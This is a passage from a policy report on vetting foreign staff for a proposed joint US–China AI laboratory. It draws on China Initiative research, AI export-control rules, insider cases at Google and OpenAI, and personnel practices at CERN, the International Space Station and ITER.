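Even if every scientist in the 214 known cases had stopped publishing, that would account for only a small part of the average fall in a group of 35,140. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom were wary of starting or continuing projects with China. Some felt they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese collaborators, because any mistake in the paperwork might attract investigators. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. Monica Bertagnolli, a later NIH director, acknowledged that government actions had created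 "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) covers all of science and engineering and begins earlier. Flynn and colleagues used names to infer who was ethnically Chinese, and dated the tensions from the start of hostility to China in the 2016 US presidential campaign. Their data on students come from CVs that researchers had posted online and include 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019.

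After 2016, the chance that an ethnically Chinese doctoral student would enrol in the United States fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students, or about 15% of the average enrolment rate. For those with earlier degrees from top universities, it fell by 5.7 points. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the United States lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 3.6 points less likely to take their first job in the United States, from a base of about 85%.

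Jia and colleagues then followed 273,316 researchers in the United States. The ethnically Chinese ones became 8–11% less productive than comparable colleagues and 10% more likely to stop publishing. The productivity of scientists in China who relied heavily on American research changed little, although Chinese teams began to cite recent American work less. If the aim was to slow China's science, this is a poor result, since most of the measurable loss was in the United States. Jia and colleagues suggest that both countries lost, because the fields hit hardest by the investigations also grew more slowly in China, but this is only a correlation between fields, and other factors could explain it.

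*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had collaborated only with other countries, all of whom had held research grants. After 2019, scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding per year than the others. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the other group.

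Some scientists responded by switching research topics, as Gang Chen did, and on average they lost less funding than those who did not. But in the most sensitive fields, including nanotechnology and electronics, those who switched lost even more. Switching also gave no clear protection to Asian or early-career scientists. The study does not show whether agencies rejected more applications or scientists submitted fewer, although the survey by Xie and colleagues makes the second explanation plausible.

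Tensions may have affected people in companies differently. A 2025 study by Sim and Hong, cited by Flynn and colleagues, found that skilled Chinese immigrants in the private sector put more effort into their jobs as relations worsened. Perhaps they felt they had to prove themselves, or feared losing their visas along with their jobs. A joint laboratory that paid company salaries might therefore keep staff who would have left a university, but people who work harder out of fear may also be slower to report mistakes.

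### Did the Initiative cause the losses?

The Initiative alone cannot easily explain the losses, which Flynn and colleagues find began around 2016, two years before Sessions announced it. They also find that Chinese applications and enrolment fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states, although federal prosecutors work in every state. The effects reached people with no professional ties to China. The losses look more like a response to a hostile atmosphere that included the prosecutions.

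The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation for the later results. China closed its borders in 2020, which would have hurt anyone who worked with Chinese laboratories. Flynn and colleagues avoid this problem because their data stop in 2019. Jia and colleagues include 2020 and 2021, but the fall in citations had already begun in 2019. They also found larger losses in fields that depended more on NIH money, which the pandemic does not easily explain. Fields with more US–China collaboration lost more too, but closed borders could also have caused that. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) concludes that politics contributed more than the pandemic to the fall in joint US–Chinese papers, which was steepest in 2021. The pandemic's effect is harder to rule out in the funding study by Li and colleagues because most of its later data come from the pandemic years.

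Visa policy may explain part of the loss of students. In 2018, the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in some sensitive fields, and officials revoked some visas. But Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no rise in student visa refusals for Chinese applicants during their study period, and enrolment had started falling before the 2018 restrictions. In mid-2020, the United States also began barring graduate students with links to China's military research. Even without any fear among professors, this could have reduced the output that Jia and colleagues measured by depriving American laboratories of Chinese students.

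China was also becoming a more attractive place to do science. Its universities were improving, and its talent programmes offered returning scientists large grants. This probably explains some of the departures that Xie and colleagues counted, since most of those scientists went to China. It does not explain the fall in student enrolment in America well. Flynn and colleagues found that about three-fifths of that fall was offset by higher enrolment in other English-speaking countries, and that students were no more likely to enrol in China. If better Chinese universities had been the main cause, we would expect more students to stay at home.

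It is harder to tell why some researchers stopped publishing. China's attractions do not seem to explain it, because a professor who moved to a Chinese university would normally keep publishing. But someone who joined a company or a secret weapons project might also stop publishing.

There is fairly strong evidence that political tensions drove away Chinese students and reduced the work of scientists with ties to China. The evidence on how much of this the prosecutions caused is much weaker, because the NIH letter, the trade war and the Initiative all came in 2018 and none of these studies can separate their effects. A government could therefore end its prosecutions, as the United States did in 2022, without persuading many of these people to come back.

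### Lessons for vetting staff

Prosecutions can show how some people took secrets and which rules hold up in court. Like the older espionage files, they cannot show what share of staff are agents. Even a 100% conviction rate would show only that prosecutors had chosen cases they could win.

Surveys and publication data help to measure the harm done by suspicion, but they cannot show whether it prevented any leaks, because prevented thefts do not appear in the data. The lost collaborations with China might include a few harmful exchanges as well as many useful ones. The studies also concern university scientists who came under suspicion after years in their jobs, whereas people considering a job at a joint laboratory would know about the vetting in advance, and those who disliked it most would not apply.

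Some of the people deterred by fear might be those a laboratory most wanted. The loss of students was larger among those from top universities, who presumably had the most offers. Fear is also likely to discourage honest applicants more than agents, because an intelligence service can prepare its agents for the questions and look after them if they fail. Suppose a laboratory would otherwise have 2,000 researchers, 4 of them agents. If fear kept away 15% of the honest researchers but none of the agents, the laboratory would lose about 300 good researchers.

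The Chinese researcher in our joint laboratory could not hide her main tie to Beijing, since her government would pay for half of the building. The questionnaire would have to cover ties that neither owner knew about, such as a second employer or a private payment. The failed prosecutions suggest that it should list exactly which ties count and explain why, and that staff should be able to correct mistakes without facing criminal charges, though anyone who lied could still be dismissed. It would be harder to persuade the researcher that honest answers were safe, because an American prosecutor or an official in Beijing might one day read the form.

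## Foreign staff in US artificial intelligence companies

A Chinese postdoc whom Los Alamos would almost certainly reject can apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These private companies do mostly unclassified work, so they can hire her without a security clearance or the Energy Department's checks. Americans, Chinese and people from many other countries already build advanced AI models together at these companies, so their staff are the closest existing equivalent to those of a joint laboratory. The main difference is that Beijing has no share in the results, so any company secret that reaches it is a leak.

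### How many of the researchers come from abroad

The companies do not publish their employees' nationalities, so the available figures describe the wider field. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites the Global AI Talent Tracker of MacroPolo, a think tank, which found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

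These numbers are a rough guide to who works at an AI company. Many company researchers publish little because their employers want to keep results secret. The country of a researcher's first degree is also an imperfect guide to nationality, since it counts a naturalised American who studied in Beijing as Chinese and misses a Chinese citizen who studied in Boston. But the general picture is fairly clear. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent.

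### The licence letter of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also cut off access for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began restoring access.

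The letter affected employees in San Francisco because of the **deemed-export rule**. Under this rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. For example, letting a Chinese engineer read a controlled file in California counts as an export to China. Defence contractors and chip makers have worked under this rule for decades, and the Tennessee professor John Reece Roth went to prison for breaking a similar one.

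A company normally applies for a licence for one named person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the person will pass the technology on. The person has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions let nationals of some partner countries see certain technology without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Separate arms regulations cover weapons-related technical data, and the policy under them is to refuse applications for Chinese nationals.

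These rules suit AI models badly because a model produces new text each time someone asks it a question, whereas an engineering drawing is either controlled or not. A researcher testing whether an unreleased model could help to build a biological weapon might receive an answer that she needed a licence to read, and nobody could have known this beforehand. Other industries log who opened which files, but Just Security recommends that AI laboratories instead log employees' questions to their models and the models' answers. The June letter avoided the problem by controlling access to the models themselves, whatever their answers contained, and it placed the same restrictions on British and Chinese employees.

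The export regulations do not count green-card holders as foreign persons, so a Chinese researcher with a green card did not need a licence to use Fable 5 in June. A national laboratory would still require an indices check for the same researcher.

A similar episode may happen again, because the settlement covered only those two models. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June. A joint laboratory on American soil would need a permanent exemption from the export rules before it opened. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could, with a single letter, bar half of the laboratory's researchers from using the model they were building.

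### What the companies do, and the government's offer

Much of the public information about the companies' precautions concerns people who already work there. OpenAI's training sessions warn employees about a stranger at a playground who brings a child along and asks about their work, and about spies who offer sex or romance. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about outsiders, according to Mint. This training is aimed at employees who are recruited as spies after they are hired, the most common type in the case files. It would not stop an agent who was planted from the start, and such an agent might learn from it.

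Limits on access matter more than training, and OpenAI's limits seem to have been loose. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that anyone who could open the company's code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in one large shared repository. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. Another source said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

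Former employees have grievances and incomplete knowledge, but a company might tolerate weak controls for the sake of speed and recruitment. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Researchers work faster when they can read each other's code, and the companies compete for people used to the openness of universities.

Better staff vetting would not have prevented every breach, because outsiders can also gain access. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival company's model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code.

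The US government has offered to help with vetting. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, its main purpose is to make national security agencies adopt AI faster. But it also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced models, which may include "assisting with personnel vetting". *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memorandum directs the FBI and the office of the director of national intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies.

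Companies that prefer to vet their own staff can decline the government's help. That help could be valuable, because only the government can search intelligence records for an applicant's name. Like the indices check, though, the search would find little about people who have spent their lives in China.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software for the supercomputing data centres where Google trains its AI models. Prosecutors said he began taking files about three years later. That would place him among staff who become a risk after they are hired, although he seems to have acted on his own initiative rather than been recruited by someone else.

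ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the method in the original indictment. Ding copied confidential material into the Notes app on his Apple computer, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own Google Cloud account, moving more than 500 files in about a year. During this time he was secretly working for two start-ups in China, one of which he had founded. A document advertising his company's services cited his experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". A colleague scanned his badge at the office to make him appear present.

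Google noticed some of the uploads in December 2023 and sent an investigator to question Ding. He said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Federal agents arrested him in March 2024.

Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of trade secret theft. A later indictment, announced by the U.S. Attorney's Office for Northern California, charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors did not charge him with acting as an agent of the Chinese government. A person can commit economic espionage without taking orders from a foreign state, so the verdict does not show that Chinese intelligence sent him to Google or directed him while he worked there.

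The prosecution of Ding was much more successful than the cases against professors under the China Initiative. Google had guarded the files and could show that Ding copied them, so the jury did not have to infer theft from an undeclared job. But the evidence became useful only after he had been copying files for a year. A check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, as the warning signs, a second employer and trips to China for business meetings, came later.

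### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October.

Alfozan was easy to vet by the standards of foreign applicants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), he had studied at MIT and Berkeley, worked at Meta for five years and received a green card in 2020. By the time OpenAI hired him in July 2025, American institutions held a long record of his adult life. His ties to Saudi Arabia were also public, and similar to those of many honest immigrants. He was listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh and had said on a podcast that he hoped to go home eventually.

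The criminal complaint alleges that he used an internal tool to find out where executives met, and that a chatbot account linked to his wife contained questions about building and hiding a recorder. He had no permission to enter the room. No camera filmed anyone installing the device, but a camera that OpenAI installed afterwards recorded him looking behind the television on 5 October. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) captions that footage as showing him planting the recorder, which appears to conflict with the complaint, because security staff had found it five days earlier. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that they found a second, similar device in his bag later the same day.

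He faces one count of using or attempting to use an electronic device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, trade secret theft or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

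The evidence of foreign government involvement is suggestive but incomplete. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors in October described messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit the engineer for an AI project in the kingdom, and said a Saudi military official had paid for his family's flights home. They left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, advance his own business, or both. A court filing also alleges that he searched for information on which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, The Indian Express reports. Yet in November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade secret theft or work for a foreign government.

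A few days later, one of them said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse still released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Tse remarked that the case before him did not, at that point, involve a "spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The next day, the government asked the court to revoke the release, and a hearing was due on 3 December. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the motion relies on Alfozan's frequent contact with Saudi officials. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to seek a delay.

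Saudi Arabia is a US partner. It is not one of the four covered foreign nations, the Justice Department's strategy on hostile states does not name it, and the GATE Act would not bar its citizens from the national laboratories. As a green-card holder, Alfozan would also have kept his access under an order like the June letter. If the allegations are true, no nationality rule that Washington has adopted or seriously debated for AI would have kept him out.

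In an earlier case, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia by passing on private information about users who criticised the kingdom. Prosecutors also charged a second employee, but he had already left the country. Friendly governments may want a company's secrets as much as rivals do, and companies have less reason to expect them to spy.

### "90% sure"

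Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, told a podcast he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. He said the laboratories did minimal vetting, while Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI ran strict background checks and limited the hiring of foreigners, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He wants compulsory checks and perhaps hiring rules like those of the aerospace industry.

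Coxon has published no evidence for the 90%. He named no agent and described no incident, and he was a researcher, not a counterintelligence officer. He was in a good position to see how carefully the companies check their staff, but weak checks would not prove that agents work there. Others make similar claims with no more support. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments to companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there".

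Still, Coxon could easily be right, and his claim is weaker than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the two companies have 10,000 employees between them and that each employee has the same small, independent chance p of being an agent. The chance that at least one is an agent is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000, which reaches 90% when p is only about 1 in 4,300, or about two agents among the 10,000 employees. Someone could share Coxon's confidence and still think that nearly every Chinese employee is loyal.

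Trying to place agents in these companies is part of an intelligence service's job, so a high chance that at least one agent works there is plausible even without inside knowledge. That chance is a reason to limit what any single employee can take, but it is much weaker support for strict hiring rules. The case for those rules depends on how many agents there are, what they can reach and whether the rules would keep them out.

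### Excluding nationalities or vetting by role

Some officials in the Trump administration see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security weakness. Barring all Chinese citizens would be simple, would not depend on Chinese records that an American company cannot trust, and would have kept Ding out of Google.

Just Security argues for vetting by role instead. Companies in other industries use technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see controlled technology and how the company screens them. Under the proposal, AI companies would adapt these plans, with stricter checks where the potential damage is greater. The last column applies the proposal to the Chinese researcher.

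| What the employee can do | Proposed check | Likely effect on the Chinese researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists | She passes unless her name is on a list |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for weapons or hacking abilities | Travel, contacts, and business or financial ties in certain countries | She has to explain visits home and regular contacts there |
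| Move the raw model weights or disable safeguards | Much closer scrutiny, drawing on the government's clearance criteria, with a long questionnaire and continuous vetting | Her family and missing records count against her |

The middle check comes from the arms export regulations, which in some cases let a company screen employees for "substantive contacts" instead of rejecting them because of their nationality. This screens for conduct, which is fairer than screening for birthplace. But almost all researchers from China have continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as their parents, so a careless reviewer could turn the check back into a nationality test.

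The two insider cases show another gap. Ding took information about data centres, and Alfozan is accused of recording conversations in a room he was not allowed to enter. Neither needed the model weights, so a company that ranked jobs only by access to models might have put both men in the lowest category. It would also have to count access to infrastructure, internal documents and the building. These kinds of access would have to be separate in practice, because vetting by role achieves little where anyone who can open the code can see most of the projects.

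Repeating the questions would also help. If Google had asked Ding about outside employment every year, he would have had to disclose his start-ups or lie and give Google grounds to dismiss him. The same question might have revealed Alfozan's talks with the Saudi royal, but only if OpenAI had asked about all foreign governments, not just rivals.

The strongest argument against excluding foreign staff is the number of people it would remove. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) argues that foreign-born researchers power America's advantage in AI. China is the main alternative destination for many of them, and Beijing actively recruits researchers, including leading ones with no Chinese ties. A ban would therefore send some of the excluded researchers, and whatever they had already learned, to the rival it was meant to hold back. Supporters of a ban could answer that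 some of these researchers will go home anyway, after learning even more. Which loss is larger depends on how many would otherwise stay for good and how much the most recent methods are worth.

Vetting by role faces a legal obstacle in California, where most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters. Under state law, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character and history must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

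NSPM-11 might offer a way round this by letting the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the state rules for a narrow set of sensitive jobs. Either change would protect intelligence sources, but the employee would lose her best chance to correct a mistake. The FBI's false information about Anming Hu was exposed because he went to trial. A researcher whose company moved her to a less sensitive project without explanation might never learn that there was anything to dispute.

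## How multinational projects clear their staff

Only one government can object to a hire at an American AI company, but CERN, the International Space Station, the ITER fusion project and NATO each belong to many governments, some of which distrust one another. Their members have had to agree whose vetting to accept, what foreign colleagues may see, and who can keep a person out.

Multinational projects clear their staff differently mostly because they keep different amounts of information secret. CERN publishes nearly all its research. In both the Space Station and ITER projects, the partners run a machine together but withhold much of the technology inside it. NATO's members share classified information, but mainly with allies.

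### CERN, where there is little to steal

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* says it shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. A Russian physicist who sends CERN's findings to the Russian government therefore reveals only what it could read anyway. CERN still has to protect passwords, personal data and expensive equipment, but it has little reason to investigate anyone's loyalty.

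Most scientists who use CERN work for universities and institutes elsewhere. CERN gives them contracts of association through these institutions, so admission depends mainly on where a person works. The US Energy Department, by contrast, considers country of birth and treats a Canadian born in Shanghai as Chinese.

Hausenloy and colleagues, who support a joint AI facility, suggest that CERN is stricter than this. In a footnote to their plan for background checks, they write that CERN scientists "working with classified information require SECRET-level clearance". They give no source, and under CERN's convention the laboratory does no military work and publishes its results, so it should have no classified research to protect. Some people at CERN may hold clearances from their own governments for other work. The sentence might also be trivially true, since anyone who handles classified information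 needs a clearance. But it is not evidence that CERN has a clearance system for a joint laboratory to copy.

Governments and the operators of nuclear facilities monitor the finances and personal connections of scientists who work there. The same footnote wrongly attributes this monitoring to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, which publishes guidance on insiders but doesn't monitor them itself.

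### How CERN parted with Russia

Russia was a non-member observer at CERN. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked there before the country invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. Later that month, its member states stopped new contracts of association for people from Russian and Belarusian institutions, according to the European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (2022). In December 2023, CERN (2023) announced that it would let its five-year agreements with both countries expire, on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia.

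Estimates of how many people this affected vary with the date. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reported over 400 researchers in summer 2024. A CERN spokesman said "less than 500" that September, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. When the agreement ended, Swissinfo's *CERN ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* reported fewer than 350, most of whom did not live in Geneva. These figures are compatible if people kept leaving or changing employers. The pre-war figure of 1,000 is not comparable because it includes several hundred scientists from an institute in Dubna that CERN did not cut off.

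About 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, told Physics Today that a few dozen scientists could not or did not want to return to Russia. Some had signed statements against the Russian government. CERN also gave priority to people it needed to run the accelerator and the experiments. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment and upgrades.

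CERN was able to remove its Russian staff slowly. Those who held passes in 2022 could keep working until the agreement ended, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), and their colleagues used the time to learn their jobs. In a laboratory with secrets, more than two years' notice would also give departing staff time to copy them. An immediate cut-off would protect the secrets better, but it would strand people who had done nothing wrong and might stop work that only they understood.

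CERN continued to work with Russian nationals employed outside Russia and Belarus. The Council's resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, applies to relations with Russian and Belarusian institutes. A Russian employed by a Moscow institute therefore had to leave, even though a Russian doing the same job for a German university could stay. This rule would be a poor way to detect spies, since an intelligence service could help its agent get the German job. But CERN was cutting ties with Russian institutions, and the rule spared many people who had left Russia or opposed its government.

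The exception for Dubna was more controversial. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) is formally an international organisation with 16 member countries, but Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees. JINR declares that its results can serve "only for peaceful purposes", according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). Ukraine's delegate at CERN, Borys Grynyov, told Swissinfo that some of JINR's research also has military uses.

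In June 2024, a proposal to exclude the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international body that Russia dominates, failed to win the necessary two-thirds majority in CERN's Council. Many countries abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed it. CERN allows no new joint projects with JINR and admits only JINR scientists who were already involved, but Russia still kept a presence at CERN through JINR. A joint laboratory with rules based on employers would have to decide when to consider which country dominates an international employer.

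### The Space Station, with separate segments and technology

The International Space Station's partners could not publish everything, because rockets and guidance systems have military uses. The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states signed the station's main agreement in 1998. Each partner has jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals on board. Astronauts move freely between the Russian and American-led segments, but engineers on the ground can work without knowing everything about the other side's modules.

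Article 19 of the agreement requires partners to hand over the technical data that others need to do their agreed jobs. Partners normally share data about safety and how the parts fit together without restriction. A partner can mark detailed design and manufacturing data as export-controlled or proprietary, and need not make any transfer that would break its own laws. A Russian engineer might need to know the dimensions of an American docking port and how much force it can bear, but not how the factory made the metal.

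NASA maintains this division at its sites through export-control plans. Each plan lists the buildings, computer systems and technical subjects open to a foreign national working there. The person needs an escort anywhere their approval does not cover. The plans limit what someone can learn without requiring NASA to find out what that person did in Russia ten years ago. They resemble the technology control plans that Just Security recommends for AI companies.

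Escorts are hardly practical in orbit, so the partners rely on a crew code of conduct, which the United States has published in its federal regulations. Crew members may use export-controlled or proprietary data only for their station duties, and must protect it for as long as the restriction lasts. But cosmonauts remain under Russian jurisdiction, so the code depends heavily on Russia's willingness to punish violations.

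Each International Space Station partner proposes its own crew members, and a panel representing all the partners reviews them. Selection principles agreed in 2001 list grounds for disqualification, including dishonesty, false statements and heavy drinking, but this review is far less thorough than a security clearance. The United States can also refuse a visa. In January 2022, the Russian space agency Roscosmos complained that the United States had refused one to the cosmonaut Nikolai Chub, who was due to train in Houston. Chub still flew to the station in 2023, with an American astronaut in his crew.

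### The cosmonaut at SpaceX

On 2 December 2025, Roscosmos announced that Andrey Fedyaev would replace Oleg Artemyev on Crew-12, a SpaceX flight to the International Space Station planned for early 2026. It said only that Artemyev had moved to another job. According to The Moscow Times (2025), the investigative outlet The Insider alleged that he had photographed and removed restricted documents at SpaceX's site in Hawthorne, California. A space analyst told The Insider that an interagency investigation had begun, and a Telegram channel claimed that Artemyev had photographed SpaceX engines. *Cosmonaut removed from SpaceX's Crew 12 mission for violating national security rules* repeats The Insider's claim that Artemyev broke US arms export regulations.

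The evidence for a security problem is thin. Meduza's *Veteran cosmonaut pulled from joint Russian–U.S. mission* (2025) called the reports of photography unconfirmed, and NASA referred questions to Roscosmos, according to ISS Tracker's *Roscosmos replaces cosmonaut on next Crew Dragon mission to ISS*. But the official explanation is odd, because partners rarely change a crew so close to launch except for health or performance reasons. A security problem is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

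If the allegation is true, the controls at Hawthorne failed to stop an experienced cosmonaut from photographing restricted material, although someone noticed. The partnership survived, and by 14 January 2026, six weeks after the announcement, Fedyaev had posed in his pressure suit at the same SpaceX headquarters for a portrait published by NASA (2026).

The International Space Station partnership had already survived the invasion of Ukraine. In July 2022, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that both countries would have someone on board even if one spacecraft was out of service. Neither side could easily run the station alone, because the Russian segment provides much of the propulsion and the American segment much of the electricity. This gives both governments a reason to keep cooperating after a scandal. Joint owners of an AI model would have less reason to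 do so, since either could leave with a working copy.

### China outside the station

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a provision in US spending laws, has barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises the work. NASA can also proceed if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the activity will not transfer sensitive technology or knowingly involve officials responsible for human rights abuses.

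The Wolf Amendment restricts NASA's dealings with the Chinese state and Chinese companies, but not with every Chinese citizen. In 2013, NASA officials wrongly refused to let Chinese nationals attend an astronomy conference at a NASA centre in California. NASA reversed the decision after some American astronomers announced a boycott and Wolf said the agency had misread his law. In 2023, NASA used the amendment's certification procedure to let researchers it funded apply to study Moon samples collected by China.

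In September 2025, NASA cut off Chinese citizens with US visas from its buildings, materials and computer networks. The ban included contractors, students and university scientists who were already contributing to its research. A spokeswoman said it was meant to keep the agency's work secure. NASA apparently no longer considered access plans and escorts sufficient, at least for Chinese citizens.

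China completed its own space station, Tiangong, in 2022. It had been planning a station since 1992, so the Wolf Amendment did not cause the project. The amendment's exclusion of China may have kept some useful technology out of Tiangong, but it did not stop China from building the station, and it gave American engineers fewer chances to see how the Chinese programme worked.

### ITER, with parts from everyone and checks by France

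ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Russia and China are both full members, alongside the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Members contribute about 90% of its components in kind, delivering finished parts instead of paying for them, according to ITER's *WAAS Talks on Science for Human Security* (2026). The EU's share is five-elevenths, and each other member's is one-eleventh.

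Much of the manufacturing therefore happens in the members' own factories. Russia provides a large magnet coil that shapes the plasma, and devices called gyrotrons that heat it, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*. Other members need to know how these parts behave and fit together, but they do not need their own staff on the Russian production line. The separation is incomplete because the members share all intellectual property the project generates, as ITER's security head explained in *ITER organization's experience ensuring the trustworthiness of individuals accessing sensitive locations* (Ramu, 2018). If staff in France invent a better way to control the plasma, Russia and China are as entitled to it as the other members.

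People who work at the ITER site need a badge. Under the *ITER Site access Procedure* (Peaucelle and Rouxel, 2018), applicants could not submit their own requests. A colleague or contractor had to submit the request, stating the reason for access, the areas and the duration, and someone else had to approve it. The French authorities could run a background check on anyone, and the result could lead to special conditions or a refusal. ITER could also refuse or withdraw access itself.

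Ramu says that for this check, ITER sends the authorities a daily file of names and dates of birth. The check might reveal a French criminal record or an entry on a watch list. Like the indices check at American laboratories, it would probably reveal very little about a newly arrived Chinese engineer.

ITER has other safeguards besides that check. New employees had an eight-month probation and an assigned "chaperon", and staff could open internal documents only if they needed them. Under the plans for the most sensitive zone, only employees could enter, and nobody could be there alone. A two-person rule is useful in a multinational project because it applies equally to a Russian, a Chinese and a French engineer, and does not depend on anyone's records. It can still fail if the two people collude, or if one doesn't understand what the other is doing.

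Russian engineers have continued to work with Europeans at ITER since 2022. In June 2026, its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, signed an agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute, a leading nuclear research centre, to exchange scientific information, train young engineers and jointly supervise doctoral students (ITER, 2026). Russia's science minister visited the French site the following month, according to Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*. China also remains a member, with the same right to take part. GPS Daily's *Fusion project with Russia faces rough sea* reports that Barabaschi has admitted to "some difficulties" because of tensions with Russia.

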